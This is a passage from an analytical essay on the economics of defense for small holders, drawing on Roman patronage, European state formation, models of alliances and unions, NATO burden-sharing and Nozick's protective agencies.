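Aldasoro and colleagues think that costs may favor attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in. But an attacker who relies on small targets has to make many attempts and avoid getting caught every time, which some security specialists call the attacker's dilemma. Suppose each attempt carries a 0.1% risk of exposure. An attacker who can make $100,000 from one large target takes that risk once. If small targets yield an average profit of $100 per attempt, making the same money takes 1,000 attempts, and the chance of exposure rises to 63%.

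Punishment protects small holders more as attacks get cheaper. If exposure costs the attacker the equivalent of $1 million, a 0.1% risk of exposure adds $1,000 to the expected cost of each attempt. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the smallest loot worth a $10,000 attempt rises only from $100,000 to $110,000, but the smallest loot worth a $100 attempt rises from $1,000 to $11,000.

A small holder can't catch attackers alone, because somebody has to collect reports from many victims and recognize the pattern. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that only 40% of British businesses that noticed a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Attackers also risk very little in countries where the police leave them alone. If AI makes every attack different, one victim's report may be less useful in protecting the next.

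### Making conquest cost more than it yields

A holder can also deter a richer attacker by resisting enough to make the attack cost more than the loot. Suppose each dollar spent on defense adds five dollars to the cost of an attack, and an attacker who is sure to win could keep half the value of what it takes. An attacker would gain $2.5 million from a holder with $5 million, so that holder has to spend $500,000 on defense to make the attack unprofitable. A holder with $1 billion has to spend $100 million. Both spend 10% of what they own, so the large holder has no advantage unless the defense also has a fixed cost.

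The result depends heavily on the five-to-one ratio, which depends on whether technology and geography favor the defender. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defense has a large advantage, a small amount of arms keeps the peace, and the amount needed rises as that advantage shrinks. The model's two states are equal and the loser of a war loses everything, so an attacker risks its own existence. A great power that attacks a small neighbor usually risks much less. It may also want a base there or want to warn other states, and then the small state has to threaten it with losses greater than the value of the small state's land and wealth.

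## Checking the prediction against history

If small owners can't afford adequate protection, they should have lost their holdings to force faster than large owners did whenever protection became more expensive. Cases where a farmer sold land to pay a debt or a cousin inherited a duchy aren't evidence about defense. The obvious cases to check are the small farms of the late Roman empire and the small states of Europe between 1500 and 1900. The rise in the number of states since 1945 also needs explaining, because it looks like evidence against the argument.

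### Roman farmers who gave up their land

In the fifth century, many small farmers in Roman Gaul handed their land to a powerful neighbor in return for protection, an arrangement historians call patronage. In commendation, a similar early medieval arrangement, a free man put himself under a lord for life. Salvian, a Christian priest living at the time of patronage, complained about it in *On the Government of God* (1930 translation), a work of moral argument. An introduction to the book, also titled *On The Government of God*, dates it to between 439 and 455.

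According to Salvian, the trouble began with taxes. The leading men of each town agreed to new levies and passed the cost on to small farmers, and when the government granted relief, the rich divided it among themselves. A farmer who couldn't pay might flee to the Goths, but he had to leave his land and house behind. Many instead asked a rich man for protection and gave him most of their property before receiving any help. This protected the father for a time but left his children with no inheritance. Some families still owed tax on land they had lost. Others abandoned their farms and became *coloni*, tenants tied to a rich man's estate, and Salvian complains that the owners soon treated them as slaves.

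These farmers lost their holdings partly because the holdings were small, but they were mostly buying protection from the tax collector. Salvian says that people who fled enemy armies went to forts. A patron offered influence over officials. Salvian's translator, Eva Sanford, notes that the rich could bribe their way to lower taxes more easily than the poor. She also quotes a Greek whom the historian Priscus met at the court of Attila the Hun. The Greek said that an injured man could not get a hearing until he had paid the judge and the judge's assistants. Such a payment is largely a fixed cost, which a man with a few fields would struggle to cover.

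The imperial laws that Sanford cites also point to taxes. In a law of 319, the government complained that some men were exploiting people in temporary need, getting the best farms without paying the tax arrears. In another, from 395, it complained of people who hid "under the shadow of the powerful" to avoid payments. A later section of the same code dealt specifically with the patronage of villages and set very heavy fines, and in 468 the government tried to invalidate wills involved in such patronage. The earlier bans probably hadn't worked, since the government kept legislating.

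Neither kind of source is neutral about causes. Emperors cared about lost revenue, so their laws would mention unpaid tax even if farmers were also afraid of robbers. Salvian wanted to prove that the Romans deserved their defeats, and he claimed, implausibly, that such oppression didn't exist among the Goths, Vandals, Franks or Huns. Some evidence suggests that protection from violence was valuable too. Paulinus of Pella, a Roman landowner, regretted that no Goths had lodged in his house, because some Goths protected their hosts when the Gothic army plundered the area as it left.

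In a later document, a model contract of commendation from eighth-century Tours, a free man says he cannot feed or clothe himself. The lord promises him food and clothing, and the man promises to serve for life in a manner fit for a free person and never to leave. The contract mentions the lord's guardianship but no attacker. In a precarial grant, an owner gave land away, often to a church, and received it back to use for life, usually for a small rent. Some owners did this out of piety, so the grants are weak evidence that owners gave up their land out of fear.

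Some farmers pooled their defense without a patron. By the fifth century, the Bagaudae, rebels in Gaul and Spain, had what Sanford describes as regular armies. Salvian says that many of the poor wanted to join them but were too weak. The Bagaudae disappear from the record soon after 449.

The Roman case therefore supports only part of the argument. Small owners lost land and freedom to larger ones, and fixed costs probably contributed. But the surviving evidence suggests that taxes, debt and hunger were much more to blame than violence, so cheaper walls or weapons would have done little for most of these farmers.

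### How many states Europe lost, and when

The best-known counts of Europe's independent political units come from the sociologist Charles Tilly. First Things' *State-formation*, a short post on a book that Tilly edited in 1975, gives 500 units in 1500 and "twenty-something" four centuries later. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) reports a later estimate by Tilly of 200 units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

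The starting number of states depends on what counts as a state. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) mapped Europe's states from 1100 to 1790, counting any territory that could tax, had its own executive and was not occupied by a foreign army. This definition includes many German cities and bishoprics that nominally belonged to the Holy Roman Empire. By this count, Europe had 263 states in 1490 and still had 215 in 1790.

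If Tilly's figure of 25 is roughly comparable, Europe lost 18% of its states in the three centuries before 1790 and almost 90% of the remainder in the next 130 years. This timing fits poorly with the usual version of the argument, which attributes the losses to military changes between about 1450 and 1700.

### Cannon, forts and the smallest viable state

Bean (1973) made an early economic version of that argument in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*. As Abramson summarizes it, siege artillery raised the fixed cost of defense beyond what local rulers could pay, so only large states survived. If F rises tenfold, so does the survival threshold F/(r − v), and a ruler needs ten times as much land to stay independent unless the land also becomes more productive.

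Military history makes this plausible. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, describe how walls that had once held out for a year could fall to cannon within hours. Italian engineers responded with the *trace italienne*, a fort with thick earth banks behind a layer of brick, which could withstand cannon fire but was extremely expensive. When Louis XIV heard what the fortress at Besançon had cost, he supposedly asked whether it was made of gold. Rulers were also raising far more money. According to Bean's notes, the Spanish royal treasury's revenue rose from 800,000 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504.

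But the new forts also made conquest more expensive. An army that won a battle still had to besiege one fortress after another, so wars lasted longer. A small state that could afford one of these forts may have been harder to conquer than before. The change was worst for rulers too poor to build one.

### When a richer state gains by attacking

Gennaioli and Voth ask a question that Bean's argument leaves open, which is whether money actually decided wars. In their model, two rulers with yearly revenues R₁ and R₂ choose whether to fight. The winner takes both revenues, but war destroys some of them, leaving a share σ. If the first ruler's chance of winning is p, that ruler gains by attacking when

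pσ(R₁ + R₂) > R₁

Suppose the revenues are 80 and 20 and war destroys a tenth of the total, which leaves 90 for the winner.

| Richer ruler's chance of winning | Richer ruler expects from war (has 80) | Poorer ruler expects from war (has 20) | Who attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | The poorer |
| 80% | 72 | 18 | Nobody |
| 95% | 85.5 | 4.5 | The richer |

When money has little effect on who wins a war, the poorer ruler has more to gain and less to lose, and wars tend to break up large holdings. The richer ruler attacks and large holdings grow when money matters a great deal. A general rise in the cost of war therefore dooms a small state only if the richer side also becomes much more likely to win.

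Gennaioli and Voth tested this prediction on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the side with more tax revenue won less than half the time, and a bigger advantage in revenue didn't help. After 1650, the richer side's chance of victory was up to three times the poorer side's. Differences in population had no consistent effect in either period.

The change around 1650 is less certain than those figures suggest. The statistical model that compares the two periods uses only 38 battles from before 1650 and 215 from afterwards. The estimated effect of money is about 40% larger in the later period, but the early estimate is so imprecise that the real difference could be much larger or zero. The battles also involve powers whose tax records survive, such as France, Austria and Prussia, so they can't show how a city of 10,000 people would have fared.

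The tax records suggest a large territory could be a disadvantage. None of the largest states in the data collected much tax per head. The Dutch Republic had little land but kept 176,000 men in its army and navy in 1700, nearly as many as England and almost three times as many as Spain. Poland was much larger, but any single member of its assembly of nobles could block a reform. Its revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to a twentieth in 1780, and its neighbors then divided it up. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, internally divided states stop trying to compete once money becomes decisive in war, because raising more tax would cost them too much and they would probably still lose.

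### Small states that lasted

Abramson found that the typical European state got smaller while the cannon and forts were spreading. The median state covered about 15,000 square kilometers in 1100 and about 290 in 1790. Small states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had lasted a century, a large one (at the 75th percentile of size) was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a small one (at the 25th).

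Abramson attributes this to cities, which made small states rich. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60% more revenue than France. Before the mass conscription of the French Revolution, a state with money could hire an army by the season, so having a small population was not a great disadvantage. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War had about 14,000. In the running example, a higher r lowers the survival threshold in the same way.

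To test this, Abramson divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometers and compared their urban populations with the number of states in each. Independence could cause a large urban population instead of resulting from it, so Abramson looked only at differences in urban population that came from how well the temperature suited wheat. Doubling a square's urban population added between about 0.4 and 0.8 of a state. The result holds in the band of cities from the Low Countries to northern Italy and outside it, so it doesn't depend only on how Abramson counted the small states of the Holy Roman Empire.

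Many of these states appeared and disappeared through family arrangements. Nassau, a county on the river Lahn in western Germany, enters Abramson's data in 1160. Two brothers divided it in 1255, and one of the halves split into three in 1303. One of those three conquered the second in 1328 and the third in 1394. A duchy of Nassau remained independent until Prussia annexed it in 1866.

Cederman and colleagues reanalyzed Abramson's maps together with a list of 346 wars between states. They confirmed that large states disappeared more often overall, but found that the pattern held only in peacetime, when states often ended through dynastic unions and other causes unrelated to war. During wars, small states were far more likely to disappear than large ones. Large states also gained the most land from war, and states that had gained land in earlier wars went on to gain more.

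The two studies agree better than their titles suggest. Cederman and colleagues measure the concentration of land in Europe by the chance that two random points lay in the same state. That chance rose from 9% in 1490 to 23% in 1790, as if Europe had gone from eleven equal-sized states to just over four. Most states were still small in 1790, but a few large ones held much more of the land. Many small states had stayed independent even as small states' share of the land shrank. The $50 million owner in the running example similarly survives but falls further behind.

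States that survived in these data also weren't necessarily permanent. Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* reports that the average European state with at least one city lasted less than a century. New rebel states did especially badly. The United Belgian States declared independence in January 1790, and Austria had crushed them by December.

### Why leagues of cities lost to kings

If scale in defense were all that mattered, small cities could have matched a king by fighting together. Several leagues did reach that scale. Abramson reports that the Swabian League, an alliance of towns in southern Germany, raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry in 1385, enough to rival any major power.

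In 1388, the Swabian League of Cities lost at Döffingen to a smaller army of nobles. About forty commissioners, one for each city, had to consent to the league's maneuvers on the battlefield. The Hanseatic League, which linked trading towns around the Baltic and North Seas, had a similar weakness. When it went to war with Denmark in the 1360s, it couldn't make all its members take part. Its strongest penalty for a city that didn't pay was expulsion.

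The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt makes this weakness central to his argument in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994). He argues that territorial states beat leagues because a king could stop subjects from free-riding, standardize coins and measures, and make treaties that bound the whole kingdom. No one in a league had the authority to do any of this. Foreign rulers therefore preferred to deal with kings, which weakened the leagues further.

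This is a rival explanation to Bean's, since the leagues had enough soldiers and money. It also suggests a different remedy for small holders. More income or more partners would help a ruler who loses because cannon are expensive, but a league whose forty commissioners can't agree on where to march needs a better way of making decisions. Adding another city would probably make the problem worse.

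### What changed after 1790

The number of states fell most during the Napoleonic Wars and the century that followed. Using a second historical atlas, Cederman and colleagues found that the chance of two random points in Europe lying in the same state rose above 30% and stayed there throughout the nineteenth century.

New ways of raising and moving armies explain some of this. France began mass conscription in 1793, and railways later let states move and feed armies of millions. Money could no longer make up for a small population as easily as it had for Venice. The argument from scale fits the nineteenth century better than the age of cannon.

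However, many small German states disappeared before there were any railways. For three centuries, the Holy Roman Empire had given them some legal protection. In 1495, it banned private war among its members and set up a court where they could sue one another. In 1803, under pressure from Napoleon, the Empire ended the independence of all but six of its roughly fifty free cities and of nearly all the lands that bishops and abbots ruled. It dissolved three years later. For centuries, most of these cities had been too small to defend themselves and had depended on a legal order that the larger powers stopped upholding.

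Nationalism also contributed. Many Germans and Italians wanted their own nation united in one large country, so the heterogeneity cost of joining a union was lower for them than it would have been in 1500. A few small states kept their independence with outside help. The great powers recognized Swiss neutrality in 1815 and guaranteed Belgium's in 1839, partly because none of them wanted a rival to control either country.

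### Why there are more states since 1945

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. One of them, Nauru, has about 12,000 people and no army. If the minimum size of a viable state had kept rising as it did in the nineteenth century, we wouldn't expect a country as small as Nauru to be independent.

Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, offer an explanation based on lower demand for defense. In their model, people live along a line, and those who live farther from their government like its policies less. A larger country spreads the fixed cost of government over more taxpayers but leaves more of them far away. It also protects its citizens better, because they have fewer foreigners to come into conflict with. The number of equal-sized countries that voters would settle on is

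N = √((g − pe)/2K)

where g is how much people dislike being far from their government, K is the fixed cost of government, p is the chance of conflict when two people from different countries meet, and e is what each of them has at stake.

Suppose g is 2 and K is 0.01. Voters settle on five countries when pe is 1.5, and on ten if the danger of conflict disappears and pe falls to zero. If K then fell to a quarter of its value, the number would double again, to twenty.

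The model also predicts that peace saves less money than people expect, because it leads to smaller countries, which pay more per head for defense. If pe falls from 1.5 to 0.72, the number of countries rises from five to eight. Defense spending per head falls by almost half, but it would fall about 4 percentage points further if borders stayed the same.

Freer trade also reduces the disadvantage of being a small country. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, point out that a country without foreign trade has a market only as large as itself. When it can sell abroad, its firms can grow without the country getting larger.

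The model was designed with the end of the Cold War in mind, and it fits that period fairly well. Cederman and colleagues' measure of concentration in Europe fell from 26% during the Cold War to 17% after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, about where it had been in the early seventeenth century. The model fits the end of colonial rule less well. Its borders change only when majorities agree, whereas Algerians fought France for almost eight years before becoming independent in 1962. Empires also often protected their colonial subjects poorly, so leaving one didn't necessarily mean giving up cheap defense.

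Cederman and colleagues put more weight on nationalism and the growing acceptance of self-determination. In Alesina and Spolaore's formula, nationalism raises g, because people object more strongly to a distant government. This can explain why empires began to break up after 1918, when Europe was hardly at peace, but not why new states survive, since Germany and the Soviet Union took over Austria, Czechoslovakia and the three Baltic states between 1938 and 1940.

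### The norm against conquest

A small state can stay independent only if something keeps its neighbors from taking it. *State Death* (2007), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, examines states that disappeared after 1816. About half of the states that existed that year are gone, but very few states have disappeared by force since 1945.

Fazal found that location was a major cause of state death. The most vulnerable states were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival may fear that the other will take the land first, so each has a reason to attack even if the buffer has little worth stealing. Poland, between Prussia, Austria and Russia, is the classic example.

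Fazal credits the decline since 1945 largely to an international norm against conquest, which the United States supported and sometimes enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Kuwait could not have done this alone, so its survival does not show that small armies have become adequate. The norm has had exceptions, such as North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975.

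It is hard to separate the norm's effect from the effects of nuclear weapons, which have made war between great powers more dangerous, and nationalism, which has made conquered people harder to govern. Cederman and colleagues mention both norms and nationalism when they discuss Russia's difficulty in taking land from Ukraine after its invasion in 2022. The interwar years suggest that a rule without an enforcer is weak, since Germany annexed Austria a decade after most states had renounced war by treaty in 1928.

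The norm mainly protects borders. Fazal argues that strong states still intervene in weak ones but now more often replace the government than annex the land. A small state can therefore keep its territory and its seat at the United Nations while losing much of its autonomy.

The table sets out what moved the smallest viable holding in each period.

| | Roman farmers | Europe, 1500–1790 | Europe, 1790–1900 | The world since 1945 |
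|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Little sign of an effect | Cannon and forts raised fixed costs, but rich cities could buy both | Conscription and railways favored large populations | No sign that small armies became adequate |
| Trade | Little evidence | Made some small cities rich enough to defend themselves | No clear effect | Let small countries sell to a world market |
| Law | Heavy taxes ruined small owners, and bans on patronage failed | The Holy Roman Empire restrained its members | The Empire abolished most of its small states | A norm against conquest protected borders |
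| Outside guarantors | Patrons, in exchange for land | Emperors, and rivals who balanced one another | Great powers protected a few neutral states | Mainly the United States |
| Smallest viable holding | Rose | Rose for poor states, less for rich cities | Rose sharply | Fell sharply |

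## Choosing between standing alone, an alliance and a full merger

Small holders who want a better-run common defense than the Swabian League's must decide how much independence to give up. They can promise not to fight one another, fight side by side under separate governments, or merge. Spolaore's contest model, which has three equal populations, quantifies each choice.

### Three populations on a triangle

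The populations, A, B and C, live at the corners of a triangle with equal sides. Along each side lies land that the populations at its two ends both want and the third cannot use. D is the amount of land on each side. A unit of land produces one unit of output, which its owner can consume or turn into weapons. Each pair divides its land in proportion to weapons, so a population with weapons W gets

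A's consumption = D × W_A/(W_A + W_B) + D × W_A/(W_A + W_C) − W_A

The same weapons count on both of a population's borders at once. On one border, an extra unit of weapons wins this much land:

D × rival's weapons/(own weapons + rival's weapons)²

Each population takes the others' weapons as given and keeps buying its own until the last unit of weapons wins exactly one unit of land, the amount given up for it.

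If D is 36, the results are whole numbers. When all three populations stand alone, each buys 18 units of weapons. The last unit wins half a unit of land on each of two borders, which just equals the one unit given up to buy it. Each population ends up with 36 units of land and consumes 18, or D/2.

### What happens when two of them cooperate

Suppose A and B cooperate while C stays outside.

Under a non-aggression pact, A and B split the land between them equally, but each still faces C alone. A's weapons can now win land on only one border, so A buys fewer, while C's can still win land on two. A and B each end up with 8 units of weapons and C with 16. With twice the weapons of either partner, C takes two-thirds of the land on both its borders. A keeps 18 units from the border with B and 12 from the border with C, for a total of 30. It uses 8 of these for weapons and consumes the remaining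 22, or 11D/18.

In a military alliance, A and B also combine their weapons against C, but each decides how much to spend. They end up with 4 units each, 8 in total, so C takes as much land as before. Each ally consumes 30 − 4 = 26, or 13D/18. The alliance gives the same protection as the pact for half the spending.

In a political union, one government buys the weapons for both partners. It takes into account the land gained on both borders with C, so it buys 18 units of weapons, as many as C does, at a cost of 9 to each partner. The union holds half the land on each border with C. Each partner again has 36 units of land and consumes 27, or 3D/4.

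| Arrangement | Weapons per partner | Land per partner | Consumption per partner | C's land | C's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 18 | 36 | 18 (D/2) | 36 | 18 |
| Non-aggression pact | 8 | 30 | 22 (11D/18) | 48 | 32 |
| Military alliance | 4 | 30 | 26 (13D/18) | 48 | 32 |
| Political union | 9 | 36 | 27 (3D/4) | 36 | 18 |

### Consuming more from a smaller share

The pact and the alliance both make the partners better off but shrink their share of the world's land. Each partner's land falls from D to 5D/6, or from 33% of the total to 28%, and C's rises to 44%. C gains more than the partners do. Its consumption rises from 18 to 32 because its two rivals have nearly stopped arming. If populations could invest what they don't spend on weapons, C would probably pull further ahead.

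Only the union keeps the partners' share of the land, but A must then decide jointly with its partner what happens on all 72 units, instead of deciding alone on its own 36. In an alliance, a small holder loses part of its holding but stays in charge of the rest, while a union protects the whole holding but takes away some of the control. Someone who cares mainly about living well would find the alliance almost as good as the union, but someone who cares about keeping a constant share of influence would not.

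### When a merger is worth its price

Against these gains Spolaore sets H, the heterogeneity cost of living under a shared government. A union beats independence if H is less than the extra consumption it brings:

H < 3D/4 − D/2 = D/4

If the two populations could also form an alliance, the union has to beat that instead:

H < 3D/4 − 13D/18 = D/36

With D at 36, the partners would accept a heterogeneity cost of up to 9 to merge if their only alternative is standing alone, up to 5 if they can form a pact but not an alliance, and up to 1 if they can form an alliance. The last limit is so low because an alliance already provides 8 of the 9 units that a merger would add.

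A workable alliance removes most of the reason to merge. Spolaore concludes that unions whose members disagree strongly over shared policies, or have little at stake in a conflict, will tend to break up once alliances become easier to form. This may be another reason why there are more states now than in 1945.

The limit of D/36 reflects only consumption. Suppose a population regards each unit of land it loses to C as half a unit of harm, on top of the lost output, because C becomes more powerful. In an alliance it loses 6 units of land, which adds 3 units of harm and raises the limit from 1 to 4.

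Quarrels inside a union, by contrast, make it less attractive. In a variant of the model, A and B spend resources on getting their own way in the joint government. The winner gets its preferred policies and the loser loses 2H. Since the two are evenly matched, each expects to lose H, as before, but each now also spends H/2 on the struggle, which raises the heterogeneity cost by half, to 3H/2. A union is then better than independence only if H is below D/6, and better than an alliance only if H is below D/54. If D is 36, those limits are 6 and 2/3.

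### Why allies spend too little

The allies in the model could reach the union's consumption without merging if each spent 9. They don't, because an extra unit of weapons wins one unit of land for the ally that buys it and another for its partner, and the buyer counts only its own gain. Suppose A and B promise to spend 9 each. If B keeps its promise and C spends 18, A does best by buying no weapons. A then consumes 30, and B consumes 21.

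Members of an alliance can free-ride, contributing too little to the shared defense because others' contributions also protect them. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives the standard explanation. Allied forces that deter an enemy protect every member, and it is often impractical to leave one out. Once NATO was defending Germany and France against the Soviet Union, defending Belgium as well would have cost almost nothing, so Belgium would have been safe whether or not it paid.

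Olson and Zeckhauser also explain why the larger ally tends to pay more than its share. They imagine two countries, Big Atlantis, which would buy ten divisions on its own, and Little Atlantis, which would buy four. When they ally, Big Atlantis still wants ten. Little Atlantis now has ten divisions protecting it, more than it would have paid for, so it buys none. The alliance also buys too few divisions. An eleventh might be worth $900 million to Big Atlantis and $300 million to Little Atlantis. If it costs $1 billion, the two countries together would gain from buying it, but neither will buy it alone.

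In practice the small ally usually contributes something, partly because free protection leaves it with more money, some of which it may spend on defense. Members also free-ride less when they are frightened enough. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew. An ally will also pay for forces that serve its own purposes.

A small holder can benefit from an alliance with a large partner that would defend the area anyway. The partner ends up paying most of the fixed cost, which may give even a holder far below the survival threshold adequate protection. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the small ally also had the better bargaining position, since the large one had more to lose if the alliance failed. However, they were considering how allies split the cost, and a much stronger partner may ask for things other than money.

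Pools that can exclude members avoid the worst of the free-riding problem. OmniSOC, the universities' shared security watch, can stop monitoring the network of a university that doesn't pay its subscription. Firms and households can often buy protection on those terms, but neighbors who share a front line usually can't.

### How well the theory fits NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 1964 data for the 14 NATO members with armed forces. They ranked the members by the size of their economies and by the share of national income they spent on defense. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The United States, the largest economy, spent 9.0%, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. Portugal was the most striking exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share. But it was fighting an independence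 movement in Angola, so much of that spending had little to do with NATO.

The shares for 2014 and 2025 come from NATO's per-head figures. The table lists members roughly from the largest economy to the smallest.

| Defense spending as a share of national income | 1964 | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 5.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| United Kingdom | 7.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
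| France | 6.7% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Poland | not a member | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Norway | 3.9% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Portugal | 7.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Lithuania | not a member | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| Latvia | not a member | 1.0% | 3.7% |

In 2014 the theory still fit fairly well, since the United States spent about four times as large a share of GDP on defense as Lithuania or Latvia. That order has since reversed. According to *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, the highest shares in 2026 will be Lithuania's 5.33%, Estonia's 5.11% and Latvia's 4.92%, all well above the American share.

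The United States, the largest ally, still bears a disproportionate share of the alliance's defense spending, with 52% of the allies' combined output in 2025 but 60% of their defense spending (Airforce Technology, 2026). That gap overstates what Americans pay to protect Europe, because their forces also operate in Asia and the Middle East. The gap is also closing, and ICDS expects Europe and Canada to supply 42.7% of total spending in 2026, up from 30.3% in 2021.

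The Baltic figures don't refute Olson and Zeckhauser outright. In their theory, a country's contribution depends on how much it values the shared defense, and they expected a country on the enemy's border to value it more. Krüger and Neugart (2026), in *Contributing to the global public good*, found this effect after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They compared each ally with an artificial control country, and members that bordered Russia or Ukraine raised their spending more than their controls did. The other members didn't cut their spending, which they might have done if they were simply relying on the front-line states.

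Still, if American forces were a complete substitute for Lithuania's own, Lithuania would have little reason to spend 5%, because its economy is so small beside America's. It is probably buying things that the United States can't be relied on to provide, such as troops already in place on the first day of a war, or some protection if the Americans don't come. Both benefit Lithuania more than Portugal, so Lithuania has a reason to pay for them itself.

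A piece from the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy institute, rejects the free-riding explanation and argues that allies spend according to the threat they see. It notes that conditions in 2022 were ideal for free-riding, since the United States was spending more than twice as much as all other NATO members combined and had a president who clearly promised to defend them. Yet European and Canadian spending rose by 54% in real terms between 2022 and 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). The rise shows that perceived threat matters a great deal. But an ally can raise its spending sharply and still spend less than would be best for the alliance, so both explanations can be right.

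NATO has tried to correct the shortfall with spending targets. In 2014 its members agreed to aim for 2% of national income, a level that only three met at the time. Revised figures from ICDS show that all but three of the members with armed forces had reached it by 2025. According to NATO (2026), the new commitment is 5% by 2035, including at least 3.5% for core military needs. If members kept such promises, an alliance could get most of the military benefit of a union without its political drawbacks. But meeting the 2% target took more than a decade, a major war in Europe and heavy American pressure, and Spain has already negotiated an exemption from the new one.

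Fixed contributions work better where NATO uses them. Members pay into its common funds by a formula based on national income, but CSIS puts those funds at about €4.6 billion in 2025, less than half a percent of the allies' defense spending.

### Adding a fixed cost and unequal partners

Spolaore's model has no fixed cost of security. Its savings come from having fewer enemies and from counting the same weapons toward two populations' defense. Adding a fixed cost changes the choice considerably. Suppose each separate armed force needs 4 units for a headquarters, radar and training schools before it can use any weapons. A population alone then consumes 14 instead of 18, an ally with its own headquarters consumes 22, and a member of a union, which shares one headquarters, consumes 25. The union is now better than the alliance if the heterogeneity cost is below 3, instead of below 1.

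At a fixed cost of 20, a population can't survive alone, because it would have only 18 units left after buying weapons. Two allies with separate headquarters would consume only 6 each, against 17 in a union, so merging would be worthwhile at a heterogeneity cost of up to 11. But if the allies share the headquarters, each consumes 16, and the limit drops back to 1. High fixed costs are therefore an argument for merging only when partners can't share the expensive items in some other way. NATO's members already share some, and at their 2026 summit in Ankara they announced further joint purchases, including tanker and early-warning aircraft.

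Spolaore's model also assumes that the populations are equal in size, but a small holder's partners are rarely the same size as it is. The model puts the union's government halfway between what A and B want. If B is much larger, the government may do whatever B wants, which doubles A's heterogeneity cost to 2H. A should then prefer the union to an alliance only if H is below D/72. Spolaore also notes that if C had much more to gain from conflict than the others, it might arm so heavily in response to a union that the members ended up worse off than before.

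The model also covers only a matching requirement, where safety depends on keeping up with a rival's weapons. Partners who need a good lock, a backup or a night watch can spend less than a union would without losing land to an outsider, and they can cover their fixed cost with a shared contract. For most firms and households, the security case for a full merger is weaker than D/36 suggests.

### Allies that fight over the spoils

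So far A and B have kept their promise not to attack each other. *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel, 2004) studies allies who cannot make that promise. Identical contestants compete for one prize, which goes entirely to the winning side. Allies pool their efforts, but if they win, they fight each other over what the prize produces. In an alliance of two, each winner spends half its working time guarding its share, so half the output is lost and each gets a quarter of what the prize could have produced.

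With three contestants and a prize worth 100, each expects a net gain of 11.1 by fighting alone. If two of them form an alliance, Garfinkel's equations give each ally an expected gain of only 3 and the outsider 64. Because the allies fear betrayal, victory is worth only 25 to each of them, so they make little effort and win one time in five. If they could commit to an equal and peaceful split, each would expect 11.1, the same as by fighting alone. The fear of betrayal therefore reduces each ally's expected gain by almost three-quarters.

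Garfinkel therefore finds no stable alliance among three contestants, whereas in Spolaore's triangle two populations gain a good deal by allying. Part of the difference is that Spolaore's partners save money by disarming along their common border, which Garfinkel's don't have. An alliance of two against one could also survive if joint forces were worth more than the sum of their parts, a result Garfinkel credits to the economist Stergios Skaperdas.

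With four contestants, alliances become possible even without trust. If they form two pairs, everyone fights less hard over the prize, since nobody expects to keep all of it. Each contestant then expects a payoff of 9.4, rather than the 6.25 it would expect if all four fought alone. A contestant who deserted its partner would expect 25 at first, but the other pair would then have no reason to stay together, and all four would return to 6.25. The alliances last only if every member foresees this and values later payoffs.

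Rivalry between allies can reduce free-riding and raise the alliance's chance of winning. In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler assume that allies divide the spoils according to what each contributed, so an ally that arms also protects itself against its partners. Weaker allies then commit a larger proportion of their resources than stronger ones, the reverse of Olson and Zeckhauser's result. Lithuania's spending fits that pattern, although Lithuania fears Russia rather than its allies.

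The danger is that the partner attacks. Niou and Zeigler cite a count of 135 militarized conflicts between allied states from 1816 to 2001. In the 1980s, Kuwait and other small Gulf states helped finance Iraq's war against Iran, and in 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Gulf states had also formed a council of their own and moved closer to the United States as a hedge against Iraq.

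## Judging whether a protector will take over what it protects

When Iraq turned on Kuwait, Kuwait could still call on the United States. A small holder with only one protector has no such help if that protector turns on it, so its safety depends partly on whether rival protectors exist. Since the 1970s, philosophers and economists have argued about whether such rivals could last without a government above them.

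### Why one agency might end up protecting everyone

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) begins with people who have no government and must enforce their own rights. At first they agree to help one another, but everyone is always on call and any quarrelsome member can summon the rest, so they hire specialists. Several protection agencies then sell their services in the same area.

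Sooner or later, clients of two agencies have a dispute and the agencies disagree about who is right. Nozick considers three outcomes:

- One agency regularly wins the fights. The loser's clients are poorly protected, so they move to the winner.
- Each agency wins near its own headquarters. People living in the other agency's area move house or change agencies, and a border forms.
- The agencies are evenly matched and agree to accept the rulings of a common court.

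In every case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes, although nobody planned it. Nozick calls the organization that runs it the dominant protective association.

This process doesn't depend on ordinary economies of scale. A small carmaker may have to charge 10% more than a large one, but its cars still run. An agency that loses every fight with a larger rival gives its clients little protection from the rival's clients, however cheap it is. Even if guarding a house cost the same for agencies of every size, people would leave the weaker agency, and each departure would weaken it further.

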